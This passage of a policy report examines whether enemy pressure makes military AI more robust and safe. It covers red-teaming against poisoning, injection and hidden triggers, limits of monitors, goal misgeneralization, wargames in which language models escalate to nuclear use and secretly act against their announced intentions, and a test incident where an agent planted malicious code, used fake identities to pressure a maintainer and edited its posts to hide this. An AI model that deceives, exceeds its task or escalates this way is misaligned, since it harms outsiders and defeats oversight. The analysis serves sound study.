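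He wants every AI programme to pass a red-team test covering data poisoning, evasion, prompt injection and model theft, with the results recorded in a standard document that accompanies the programme. Certification would be more thorough for riskier systems. Office software would get an automated check within 72 hours, intelligence aids would get a 15-day review if another service had already certified them, and weapons and targeting systems would get a full examination.

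The proposal would close the gap between the two sets of rules, but its lowest tier looks too lenient. Courtney puts document summarising in that tier, although a summariser may read documents that an enemy has written. An automated check can run known attacks quickly, but developers are most likely to have prepared for those attacks.

### Weak red teams, secrecy and expiry

A red team may be less capable than the enemy it represents. *AI Integrity* (2026) proposes government-led exercises against leading AI companies. It notes that cybersecurity teams usually lack expertise in attacking models, while machine-learning specialists may lack the operational skill of a hostile state, and it recommends separate exercises for each group. Separate exercises make recruiting easier but could miss attacks that need both kinds of skill. Bastian told DARPA that the agency has not yet fully explored such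 combined attacks.

Hiring two teams to search for faults independently gives a rough estimate of how many both have missed. If one team finds ten faults and the other finds eight, with four in common, the second team has found 40 percent of the first team's faults. If it has also found about 40 percent of all the faults, there are about 20, of which the two teams have found 14. The true number is probably higher, because both teams tend to find the easy ones.

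Secrecy also makes defences harder to test. A published list of faults would help the enemy, so DARPA requires secret clearances for SABER's field events and reviews anything participants want to publish. But outsiders could break so many academic defences because the designers had published them. A secret defence gets less of this scrutiny, and the few people allowed to examine it may share its designers' assumptions.

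TrojAI offers a possible compromise by publishing its methods and scores while keeping the test data hidden, although Reese and colleagues admit that fewer outside researchers took part than they had hoped. Lessons can also fail to spread within the armed forces. Courtney writes that each American service sets its own standard of evidence, so an Air Force test of a model carries no formal weight with the Navy.

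Even a good test result is no longer reliable once either side changes something. *The DoDs Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma*, by two former Pentagon directors of operational testing, describes software updates that now take hours or weeks, and cites the Navy's update of its Aegis combat software at sea in 2024. Quick retraining, the remedy Moore favoured for tyres on bombers, has the same drawback, since no red team has attacked the new version.

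Courtney proposes automatic monitoring of all programmes and yearly updates to the evidence for each fielded system. But the Pentagon wants the newest commercial models in service within 30 days of release. If a company releases four models a year, the armed forces could replace the tested model several times before the next yearly update. They can rerun every known attack on each new version to catch old faults that have returned, but finding new kinds of attack requires skilled people to search again.

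An enemy does not announce a new attack, so the National Academies recommended software that monitors a system in use for signs of declining performance. Testers can check the monitor by staging an attack to see whether it triggers an alert. The monitor works best against attacks that spoil many decisions, and may not detect a trigger that the enemy saves for a single important target.

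## Do militaries pay for robustness when they also want speed?

The argument's fourth step is that armed forces will give up money, time or performance for robustness. American decisions since the spring of 2025 count mostly against this. The Pentagon has made speed its main measure of progress in AI and has cut the independent office that checks whether weapons work. Congress wants speed too, but it has also passed laws on protecting military AI from attack.

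### The memorandum of January 2026

The Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Department of Defense, issued its AI strategy memorandum on 9 January 2026. Under the heading "Speed Wins", Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

Hegseth did not define alignment. He may have meant how faithfully an AI pursues its users' goals, or only agreement among the Pentagon's offices. Neither is robustness, since a missile seeker can pursue the intended goal and still miss a bomber covered in tyres. His instructions on testing and buying are better evidence of how much he would give up for robustness.

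Hegseth told officials to eliminate "blockers" to a list of things that includes "test and evaluation and certification". This could mean removing whatever delays the tests, or removing tests that delay fielding. The list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which favours the second reading. Lopez's *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes a speech in which Hegseth called such barriers "operational risks".

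A monthly Barrier Removal Board may waive any requirement that is not in statute. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons calls for realistic tests that include enemy action, but the directive is department policy, not law, so the board could apparently waive those tests.

Hegseth also wants the newest commercial models in service within 30 days of their public release, and he made this a "primary procurement criterion". The only other one is "model objectivity", which he linked to avoiding ideological tuning. The public text does not make resistance to attack a primary criterion. Hegseth mentioned robustness once, when he wrote that models are "becoming smarter and more robust every day". He seems to expect each new release to be more robust. Google's tests of Gemini give some reason to doubt this, because the newer model resisted old attacks far better than attacks designed for it.

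Other parts of the memorandum suggest that Hegseth does want AI that works against an opponent, and hopes to get it more through frequent replacement than through long testing. He wants feedback from users within days, and updates "faster than the enemy can adapt". He ordered better simulations for staying ahead of enemies that use AI, and systems with replaceable parts, which would make it easier to swap out a model that the enemy has learned to fool. The same strategy includes Swarm Forge, the project on fighting with and against AI.

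### Fewer independent testers

Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, in 1983, after scandals over weapons such as the M16 rifle, which malfunctioned in Vietnam. The director reports to both the secretary and Congress. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office cut to 30 civilians and 15 military personnel. He said a review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed weapons delivery, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). He expected the cuts to save $300 million a year.

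The order cut authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30, but some of the 126 were vacant. Breaking Defense reports that 106 civilians were in post, while a defence official told DefenseScoop there were 82, so the order cut the actual civilian staff by between 63 and 72 percent.

The fullest assessment is *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress. Staff told the auditors that they now had more programmes to oversee, some in unfamiliar fields, and that weapons were more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortfalls. The testing office's oversight list fell from 265 programmes to 173 in a year, although some of the dropped programmes had finished testing or ended.

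The cuts were uneven in ways that matter for AI under attack. According to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), the office lost its directorate for emerging technologies, and staff reported a lack of expertise in electronic warfare, which includes jamming and spoofing. Cyber assessment fared better. GAO figures show that its posts fell from 10 to 5 and then recovered to 9 by January 2026, when the whole office was back up to 45. Land warfare posts fell from 19 to 4 and recovered only to 5.

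Many new systems also go through a faster procurement route called the middle tier of acquisition. In February 2026 the office was overseeing 15 of roughly 110 such efforts, and its staff feared that the services could use this route to avoid legally required tests.

GAO found a higher risk of hidden faults but did not identify a fielded weapon that had one. The lack of known cases is not very reassuring, because fewer testers will find fewer faults. The public can also check less. In a letter that the Office of Senator Warren (2026) released in August, Democratic lawmakers complained that all the testing office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by 31 July.

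The Pentagon's Responsible AI Division is also short of staff. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, reports that it had filled 3 of its 10 posts by February 2026, and that 29 of the 64 efforts in the Pentagon's responsible AI plan were unfinished in April. She quotes Owen Daniels of CSET, the Georgetown research centre, who says responsible AI "should be considered the same as operationally effective AI". His view is close to the claim that safety and capability rise together, but the Pentagon has not staffed the division accordingly. The problem predates Hegseth's tenure, since the division's working council had stopped meeting by late 2024.

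### What Congress requires

The defence act for 2026 became law three weeks before the memorandum. The waiver board cannot set aside its requirements, which include:

- a security policy for all military AI within 180 days, covering data poisoning and jailbreaks, according to a summary by Legis1;
- security rules for buying AI, which the advocacy group behind ARI's *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA* expects to give vendors a commercial reason to guard against poisoning and theft;
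- a team to oversee the assessment of AI models, with a deadline of 2028 for major systems, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025);
- a budget request large enough for the test office to carry out its duties.

These laws are the best American evidence for the fourth step, because they require the Pentagon to work on resisting attack. Their effect so far is less certain. A new model may reach troops in 30 days, while the assessment of a major system can wait until 2028. Courtney found that the security rules do not make red-teaming a formal phase of testing. The lawmakers who wrote to Hegseth in August believe the Pentagon is not meeting the requirement on the test office's resources.

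Congress may go further. The House committee text of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) contains a section on the test office's deputy directors, whose senior posts the 2025 order abolished. The House passed its bill by 216 to 212 in July, but in mid-September it still had to agree on a final version with the Senate, according to POGO (2026), a government spending watchdog. Legislators also want new weapons sooner. The Senate Appropriations Committee criticises the "lagging pace" at which the Pentagon buys innovative technology in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*.

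### Why an enemy makes delay costly

Hegseth explained his reasoning in a November 2025 speech quoted by Military Times: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." Acquisition risk is the chance that a purchase goes wrong, and operational risk is the chance of failure in combat. The trade makes sense when soldiers would otherwise fight without a system they need. But an undetected weakness in a fielded system is also an operational risk, so buying faster can increase both risks.

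An enemy creates pressure for both robustness and speed, because it can exploit brittle software but can also field its own AI first and find targets sooner. Jamming adds to both pressures. In an April 2026 paper, ARI calls the loss of communications the strongest operational case for autonomy, because a drone that cannot reach its operator needs software to continue its mission, but jamming also cuts off the person who might have noticed the software making a mistake.

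Delay is much easier to see than brittleness. Everyone knows when a system is late, but the harm from brittleness depends on an attack that may come years later or never. An official who holds back a system for another round of tests will probably have to answer for the delay. If the official skips the tests and the system fails under attack in five years, someone else may be in charge.

### Why buyers may not notice brittleness

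A demonstration rewards clean accuracy unless someone attacks the system during it. Each of the seven leading projects in the January strategy had six months to give its first demonstration. Hegseth also wants future funding to depend mainly on how much people use a system and how it affects missions. A brittle system can be widely used until an enemy attacks it. Mission results could reveal the brittleness, but only in a war or an exercise in which the other side tries to deceive the system.

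Contractors usually know more than the buyer about their products' weaknesses. Toh and Ayoub (2026), in *The Business of Military AI*, question whether the Pentagon can get the data it needs to monitor proprietary systems. They also find that technology companies have a growing role in policy on testing their own products. The military's AI inventories are secret, which makes outside checks difficult. Under these conditions, a company that spends an extra year on robustness may be unable to prove the benefit, and could lose the contract to a competitor that spent the year on features.

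Militaries may be slow to correct this in wartime, because they have no evidence of a launcher their system missed or a trick the enemy is holding in reserve. ARI points out that requirements also become harder to impose over time, as programmes gain supporters and troops come to depend on the equipment. It wants companies to demonstrate robustness before they receive a contract. This would help only if the tests included attackers the company had not prepared for.

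### When quick updates are a defence

Fielding a system quickly can also make it more robust. A red team will not think of everything an enemy might try, so use in the field reveals faults that more testing might have missed. If the developers then repair each fault quickly, the enemy has less time to exploit it. Software can also be out of date by the time a long test ends. In December 2025, GAO found that the policies governing most weapons spending largely neglected repeated testing and user feedback.

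How fast is fast enough? Take the brittle system from the earlier illustrative model, which is right 95 percent of the time until the enemy finds a trick and 20 percent of the time afterwards. Suppose the enemy needs A days to find each new trick, and the defender then needs D days to restore the system. Over many rounds,

average accuracy = (0.95 × A + 0.20 × D) / (A + D)

If the defender takes as long to make a repair as the enemy takes to find a trick, the average score is 0.575, slightly worse than the robust system's 0.60 under constant attack. If the robust system deters attacks, it scores 0.88, and the defender can match that only by making repairs about ten times as fast as the enemy finds tricks.

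The defender also needs time to notice the attack and develop a fix, not only to install it. In the next table, the enemy is assumed to need 90 days for each new trick.

| Days to notice | Days to develop a fix | Days to install it | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5 | 30 | 0.56 |
| 60 | 5 | 1 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 5 | 30 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 0.87 |

Hegseth's 30-day target covers only how soon a finished model reaches the troops. In this example, faster installation helps much less when nobody notices the attack for two months. Quick updates therefore depend partly on people who look for failures, and a department that cuts its testers may be weakening the defence it intends to rely on.

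The calculation favours the defender because it treats every repair as successful and free of new weaknesses. A new commercial model may not repair anything, since its developer probably did not train it on bombers covered in tyres. It could disrupt an attack tailored to the old model, but attacks often transfer between models, and the enemy can start practising on a public model the day it comes out. Updates also come too late if the enemy saves an attack for a battle that lasts a few hours.

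### Ukraine and China

American policy does not show what other armed forces would do, or even what American ones would do after fighting for years against an enemy that jams and deceives them, as Ukraine has. Toh and Ayoub report that autonomous drones from American start-ups made many errors in Ukraine, were hard to repair and failed against fairly basic jamming. Ukraine has made only limited use of them, but the cheap guidance module that takes over when jamming cuts a drone's radio link is now common there.

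This is evidence that an army will pay to resist an enemy when the failure is obvious. A pilot whose screen goes blank knows at once that something is wrong, and a unit can compare two manufacturers' drones within days. A poisoned database gives no such clear signal. The guidance module also deals with a lost radio link, so its popularity does not show that Ukraine would pay more for a classifier that is harder to fool.

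The procurement requests that Probasco and colleagues collected suggest that China's PLA wants both speed and robustness. It asked for software that copes with camouflage and jamming, but usually allowed only a few months. It is unclear from the requests whether the PLA would wait an extra year for a version that was harder to deceive.

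## Do opponents attack the safeguards that protect civilians and prevent escalation?

An enemy that jams drones gives their owner an obvious reason to improve them. It may not put the same pressure on software that counts civilians or advises a leader in a crisis. Three tests help to predict whether it will:

- Gain: does the opponent benefit when the safety property fails?
- Means: can the opponent cause the failure?
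- Cost: does the failure make the user fight worse?

If all three answers are yes, war gives the user a strong reason to fix the problem. But if the failure does not make the user fight worse, the enemy can benefit from it for years while the user has no military reason to pay for a fix.

### Enemy vehicles

A missile launcher that software mistakes for a civilian lorry meets all three tests. The launcher survives, its crew can cause the mistake with paint or nets, and the launcher keeps firing at the other side. Matviyuk, a source quoted by Air Force Times on Ukrainian drones, says automatic targeting catches less than half of the targets because they are camouflaged. In Pentagon data from 2024, Maven was about 60 percent accurate, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30 percent in conditions such as bad weather. Maven has probably improved since, but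 the gap shows why an army would pay for better recognition.

Some of that money also protects civilians. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) points out that targeting models can misidentify civilian vehicles in unfamiliar terrain. A model that learns to tell vehicles apart in more places should be less likely to mistake civilian vehicles for military ones, or the reverse, and will waste fewer missiles on civilian vehicles.

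### Hitting the target and missing the families

Recognising a military building is a different task from knowing whether civilians are inside it. In an invented example, two systems each find 95 of an enemy's 100 military buildings, and families live in 10 of those 95. The army cancels a strike whenever the software reports a family.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Military buildings found | 95 | 95 |
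| Buildings with families that the system reports | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Strikes carried out | 86 | 93 |
| Strikes on buildings with families | 1 | 8 |

A buyer who counts targets struck will prefer System B, because its failure to notice families raises its score.

Real systems could easily differ in this way. A satellite picture may show a radar dish on a roof but not the people in the building, who come and go during the day. A picture taken after a strike shows whether the building collapsed but not who died. Developers therefore get much better feedback on targets than on civilians. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the answer afterwards. He also said that armed forces rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, "so they don't get them".

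Language models could add a further bias, even without enemy interference. IAPS warns that a decision support system may give its operators the answers they want, for example by understating civilian deaths when an accurate estimate would complicate the mission.

### The school at Minab

The American strike on a primary school in Minab, on the first day of the Iran war, is a well-documented case of civilians going unnoticed. Airwars (2026), which tracks civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, most of them children, and some counts are higher. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November, so most of what is known about the cause comes from officials who spoke to journalists.

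The school stood on the same block as buildings that the Revolutionary Guard's navy used, and Just Security describes those buildings as a lawful target. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation of how the school came to be hit. American databases had listed the whole compound as military for years. A wall apparently separated the school from the base by 2017, and a satellite picture from 2018 showed a football pitch and playground markings. One analyst spotted the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main intelligence database. Senator Kaine complains in a letter (Office of Senator Kaine, 2026) that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target".

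AI probably did not choose the school as a target. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials who said that the compound would have come from a list people compiled over decades, and that the armed forces mostly use AI to find unknown or moving targets. Analysts had missed the new walls, and had either missed public information about the school or failed to add it to the database.

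In Bloomberg's later account, software played a larger role in the strike, though a smaller one than Erfan's title suggests. The officials Bloomberg interviewed named reliance on AI as one cause, along with old intelligence and staff cuts. Maven had cut the time needed to build and check target lists from hours to minutes. Some Central Command staff reportedly expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence, but it did not. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there was no evidence its software caused the strike.

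The two accounts are compatible. On the public evidence, the false information that the school was a barracks came from people, not from a model. Maven then helped others act on it faster than they could check it. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Opinio Juris, 2026) similarly argues that AI can amplify existing failures without creating them.

Iran benefited politically from the strike, because the controversy over AI has supported its claim that the war is illegal. But Iran did not cause the mistake, and the mistake hardly weakened the American campaign, in which the school was one of about 13,000 targets. Iran therefore gave the Pentagon very little military reason to prevent another such mistake.

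Better software might have prevented this strike. Albergotti notes that an internet search or a closer comparison of satellite pictures could have revealed the school. After the strike, according to Erfan, Palantir gave Maven new functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. These functions could also have military value. If an enemy moves its troops out of a listed barracks, a missile aimed using old data will hit an empty building. An enemy that exploits old target lists this way gives the other side a reason to keep them current, and that would protect any school that has since opened on the site.

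### When an opponent exploits the protection of civilians

Iran played no part in the error at Minab, but an opponent can deliberately exploit the protection of civilians. It may disguise its forces as civilians, hide them among real ones, or try to provoke a strike that kills civilians. The law of war forbids using civilians as shields and posing as a civilian in order to attack, but a losing army may do both. These three tactics put different kinds of pressure on the other side's AI.

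Disguise meets all three tests. An ammunition lorry painted as an ambulance gets through, the disguise requires only paint, and the ammunition is later used against the side that let it pass. IARPA's example of a hidden trigger that makes a model classify soldiers as civilians works the same way. The deceived side has good reason to respond, but its response may make real civilians less safe.

Suppose 100 military and 900 civilian lorries use a road. The software scores each lorry and flags those above a threshold. The table shows what might happen after the enemy repaints its lorries in civilian colours.

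| | Military lorries flagged | Civilian lorries flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Before the repainting | 90 of 100 | 9 of 900 |
| After it, with no change to the software | 30 of 100 | 9 of 900 |
| With a lower threshold | 70 of 100 | 180 of 900 |
| With a second sensor that detects heavy cargo | 70 of 100 | 9 of 900 |

Lowering the threshold and adding the second sensor restore the same military performance. Lowering the threshold costs nothing and takes a minute, but if the army attacks every lorry the software flags, it hits 20 times as many civilian ones. Adding the sensor costs money and takes time, but keeps civilians as safe as before. Enemy pressure is the same in both cases, so the outcome for civilians depends on whether anything makes the army take the 180 civilian lorries into account.

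By contrast, an opponent who hides among civilians benefits when the safeguard works. If software correctly detects families next to a gun and the army holds its fire, the gun survives. The army then has a military reason to weaken the safeguard, perhaps by accepting more expected civilian deaths per strike. More accurate counting of civilians would not remove that reason, though it could help the army find a time when the families are away or choose a smaller bomb.

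An opponent that wants to provoke a strike benefits when the safeguard fails. It might fire a rocket from beside a clinic and hope that the other side's software detects the launcher but misses the patients. This tactic targets the safeguard that protects civilians, and an army that notices the clinic can avoid the trap. Whether the army pays for that ability depends on how much the deaths would hurt its cause. A government has less to fear from the provocation if it expects to get away with denying responsibility or if its supporters don't mind the deaths.

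### Language models in simulated crises

Escalation is harder to study in practice because a serious case could be a catastrophe, so researchers have instead put language models in charge of imaginary countries. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024) is an early study of this kind. In each simulation, one model controlled eight countries for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack. All five models tested, which are now several generations old, escalated at times, in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases a model used nuclear weapons.

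In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers over 21 games and 329 turns. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's next move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from its announcement. Both sides moved at once. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war. The game occasionally replaced a choice with a more aggressive one, and only the affected player knew this was an accident.

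The table gives the share of each model's games in which it reached each level.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons, or went further | Threatened a strategic nuclear strike, or went further | Reached strategic nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86 percent | 64 percent | 0 percent |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79 percent | 29 percent | 7 percent |
| GPT-5.2 | 64 percent | 36 percent | 14 percent |

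Only Gemini deliberately chose strategic nuclear war, and it did so in one game. GPT-5.2 reached it twice because accidents escalated its already extreme choices. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. Rivals de-escalated after only 25 percent of nuclear threats and attacks.

GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. It lost every game against another model when there was no deadline, but won 75 percent when there was one. Payne notes that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from the effect of the scenario. Still, a tester who saw only the games without deadlines would have thought GPT-5.2 was a cautious adviser.

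These results count against the idea that having an enemy improves safety. GPT-5.2's rivals exploited its restraint. They learned that they could pressure it without much risk, and it did better once it responded more forcefully. An army that chose its AI adviser by victories in a game like this would be selecting for willingness to escalate.

The game probably understates the cost of escalation, since every match had a winner, even when a player used nuclear weapons. A real country might rather lose a province than win a nuclear war. Payne also had no human players for comparison. He cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues that included national security experts, and he says the models in it were significantly more aggressive than the people.

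In *DoD's AI Balancing Act*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, Panter objects that tests of this kind do not resemble responsible use, because researchers often take a commercial model without adjusting its instructions, its training or how people would use it. The article describes a counter-study in which simply telling a model to "be cautious" or to "consider de-escalation" significantly reduced escalation. Panter expects purpose-built systems with further controls to do much better, and worries that too much scepticism would give less scrupulous rivals an advantage.

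This is a fair objection to treating the percentages as forecasts. Nobody proposes to give a chatbot sole command of a nuclear arsenal, and such an instruction is an easy safeguard to add. But the article gives no figures for the improvement, and GPT-5.2's change under deadlines is a reason to test whether the instruction still works when a model is about to lose. A government could also delete the instruction in seconds, without any enemy hacking, if it thought caution was making it lose a crisis.

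### Rivals, third parties and false alarms

Two rivals in a crisis usually both lose if one starts a war by mistake, so an opponent has little to gain from making the other side's AI more aggressive. Scharre and Depp (2026) report in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that China and the United States publicly agreed in November 2024 that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons. Because rivals share an interest in avoiding accidental war, militaries cannot rely on enemy attacks to expose a system that escalates too readily.

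Countries have reasons of their own to be careful. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article in a national security journal, argues that leaders want to keep control over escalation and armed forces want systems that work, so they have little reason to fully automate nuclear warnings. It expects countries that doubt they could retaliate after a nuclear strike to make more dangerous choices. If that is right, an enemy can increase the danger by getting better at finding a country's submarines and mobile launchers, because that country may then feel it has to react faster.

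A third party may want a war that both rivals are trying to avoid. For example, a small country losing to one great power might hope to draw in another, and an armed group might want two of its enemies to weaken each other. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* warns that outsiders as well as adversaries might hack or spoof an early-warning system. False alarms can also happen by accident. In 1983 a Soviet system wrongly reported an American nuclear attack, and the officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a malfunction and reported it as one. Someone faking an alarm could time it for a crisis, when the officer on watch would be more likely to believe it.

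Interference by a skilled third party would meet all three tests, because a country that goes to war over a forgery suffers terribly. But defending against it can conflict with defending against the main rival. A rival planning a surprise attack wants the warning system to miss real missiles, while a third party forging an attack wants it to report missiles that do not exist. For example, a rule that accepts a warning from any one sensor misses fewer real missiles than a rule that requires two sensors to agree, but it lets through more fakes. A country that fears its rival most will lean towards accepting a single sensor's warning, which makes forgery easier.

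The same problem arises well below the nuclear level. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe a border-patrol system that mistakes warning shots for an attack and returns fire, or recommends it. Quick return fire protects the soldiers nearby, so their army may count it as good performance until the shooting spreads. The other side normally wants to avoid being shot at, but a government looking for an excuse to invade could order the warning shots to provoke return fire.

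### Law, allies, voters and commanders

Other pressures can protect civilians where the enemy exerts none. The law of war requires an army to take all feasible precautions, whether or not the enemy is deceiving it. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence at Minab showed a failure to take such precautions. The law is less clear about software that gives bad advice. IAPS wants the Pentagon to make a named person accountable for each attack in which AI generated or recommended the target.

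Legal duties alone had not prevented earlier mistakes. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) compares Minab with two American strikes in Afghanistan. One hit a medical facility in 2015 and killed at least 42 people, and the other hit misidentified people in 2021 and killed 10 civilians. According to Erfan, the Pentagon had also cut its staff for preventing civilian harm by about 90 percent before the Iran war. Central Command's team went from ten people to one, and nobody whose job was to prevent civilian harm reviewed the Minab site.

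Public opinion can restrain a military only if people learn about its mistakes. President Trump said on 7 March that Iran had carried out the strike. ProPublica reports that the next day the research group Bellingcat said it had authenticated a video of a Tomahawk, a missile that only the United States is known to have in this war, hitting next to the school. Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported in October that the Pentagon would hold back its findings until after the midterm elections. Fear of voters can therefore lead officials to hide mistakes as well as prevent them.

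An ally that lends bases or shares intelligence can privately ask how the software counts civilians, and withdraw its help if the answer is poor. This gives the army using the software a military reason to care about civilian counts, because it would fight worse without the base. The threat is weaker when the ally depends on that army for its own defence.

Whether a commander wants an accurate count of civilians also depends on the commander's aims. By July the head of Central Command had reportedly told Washington that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted, yet the war went on. When few valuable targets remain, each further strike achieves less, but killing a family does as much political damage as before. A commander who needs local people's cooperation or a negotiated peace then has a practical reason to want an accurate count, while one who reports progress in targets per day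 does not.

Palantir's changes to Maven suggest that pressure from sources other than an enemy can lead a company to improve its software within months. But Palantir made these changes after the deaths, and a buyer could have asked for the same functions beforehand.

### What enemy pressure improves

An enemy mainly gives an army reasons to improve what its AI can perceive. It has less effect on how much risk the army will accept of harming civilians or starting a wider war, and sometimes leads the army to accept more.

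| Safety property | Enemy pressure is likely to improve it when | It is likely to do little or harm when |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising disguised enemy vehicles | Missed vehicles cause losses that the user can see | A cheaper remedy is available, such as more interceptors |
| Telling fighters from civilians | The user responds with better sensors or training | The user responds by lowering its threshold for attack |
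| Noticing civilians near a real target | The enemy tries to provoke strikes, and civilian deaths would damage the user's cause | Nobody counts the deaths, or the enemy uses civilians as shields |
| Rejecting false warnings of attack | A third party might forge one, and the user takes this seriously | The user fears a surprise attack more than a false alarm |
| Restraint in a crisis | Escalation would clearly leave the user worse off | The rival takes restraint for weakness |

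Noticing civilians and staying restrained are therefore the properties that most need to be set as requirements, rather than left to pressure from the enemy. They also need different tests from those used for deception. A red team that only hides tanks or sends false data will not discover that a system overlooks civilians, or that an AI adviser recommends reckless action near a deadline.

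## Does fighting an enemy expose an AI that has learned the wrong goal?

An AI adviser might recommend escalation because its developers rewarded the wrong behaviour. Goal misgeneralization could also lead it to recommend escalation, even if they rewarded the right behaviour, because it may have learned a different goal that earned the same reward in training. Such a system stays capable in new conditions but uses its abilities to pursue the wrong goal. An enemy keeps creating new conditions, so war might expose such goals, and armies would then have to fix them.

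### The agent that went right

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization. The best known uses CoinRun, a video game with software-generated levels. The player starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Touching the coin scores 10 points and ends the level, and nothing else scores.

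1. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. The agent learned by trial and error to reach it.
2. In testing, the researchers moved the coin to a random place that the agent could reach.
3. The agent still avoided the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end.

Throughout training, getting the coin and going right earned the agent the same points, so the scores favored neither goal.

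A test score can easily make a wrongly learned goal look like partial success. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59 percent of test levels, compared with 55.5 percent for a simple program that moved right at random, sometimes jumping. The program scored that high because the coin is often in its path.

Langosco and colleagues also found that putting the coin in a random place in just 2 percent of the training levels made the agent much more likely to go for the coin.

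### A planner that hunts launchers

A hypothetical military planning program recommends where to strike. Its developers train it in simulated exercises in which an enemy fires missiles at a port, and they reward it for ending the attack quickly, which is exactly what the army wants. But in every exercise the enemy keeps firing until it loses its last launcher, so a planner that has learned to destroy launchers gets the same reward as one that has learned to end the attack.

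| Situation in a real war | Planner that learned to end the attack | Planner that learned to destroy launchers |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers are firing at the port | Strikes the launchers | Strikes the launchers |
| Wooden decoys stand among the launchers | Strikes the real ones | Strikes the real ones |
| All the launchers rely on one radar | Strikes the radar | Hunts the launchers one by one |
| The enemy stops firing and offers a truce | Holds fire | Strikes the remaining launchers |

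Tests based on the first two situations cannot distinguish the planners. In the third, the wrong goal wastes time, and an observant officer might ask why. In the fourth, it could restart the war. A commander could still reject the recommendation, but it would look like the planner's many earlier, correct lists of genuine launchers.

### Unreliable, compromised or misaligned

CNAS's *Off Target* (2026) distinguishes misalignment from two other reasons a military system might fail. An unreliable planner makes mistakes, such as missing a launcher in poor light. Ordinary software can be unreliable too, as in 1991, when a timing error stopped an American Patriot battery from intercepting a missile that killed 28 soldiers. A compromised planner fails because an enemy has interfered with it, for instance by planting a hidden trigger that makes it spare any launcher with a certain mark. A misaligned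 planner may identify launchers correctly and be free of tampering, yet strike them during a truce.

Misalignment can therefore arise in training, without an adversary. CNAS adds that it can do more harm as capability grows, whereas greater capability normally makes an unreliable system better. Suppose an upgrade raises the success rate of the planner's strikes from 60 to 90 percent, so that it destroys 18 of 20 launchers instead of 12. The extra six are a gain if the launchers are still firing, but if the enemy has just accepted a truce, they are six more launchers destroyed in breach of it.

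In this case the upgrade may not matter much, because a single strike could end the truce. A larger danger is that the army sees good results and lets the planner launch strikes without approval. CNAS expects this kind of pressure, because more capable systems are more useful with wider access and authority.

A misaligned system's errors also tend to point in the same direction. An unreliable planner might miss one launcher and hit the next, but a misaligned planner would keep pursuing the wrong goal. CNAS warns that such a system may also resist correction.

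In its March 2026 paper, CNAS noted that researchers had seen worse misalignment in experiments than in deployed systems. Four months later, a test in Britain affected real people.

### An attack that nobody ordered

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, asked AI agents to break into a simulated network and retrieve protected data. UK AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of those runs, an agent also took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the internet. Anthropic's model Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the 10, out of 43 runs in all, according to the company's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

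In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

AISI attributes this conduct to the agent's persistence with a hard task and describes no outside attacker. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, but AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking and not specifically told the agent to leave outsiders alone. Some prompts also contained errors that made the task seem impossible within its intended limits, although the agent also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions.

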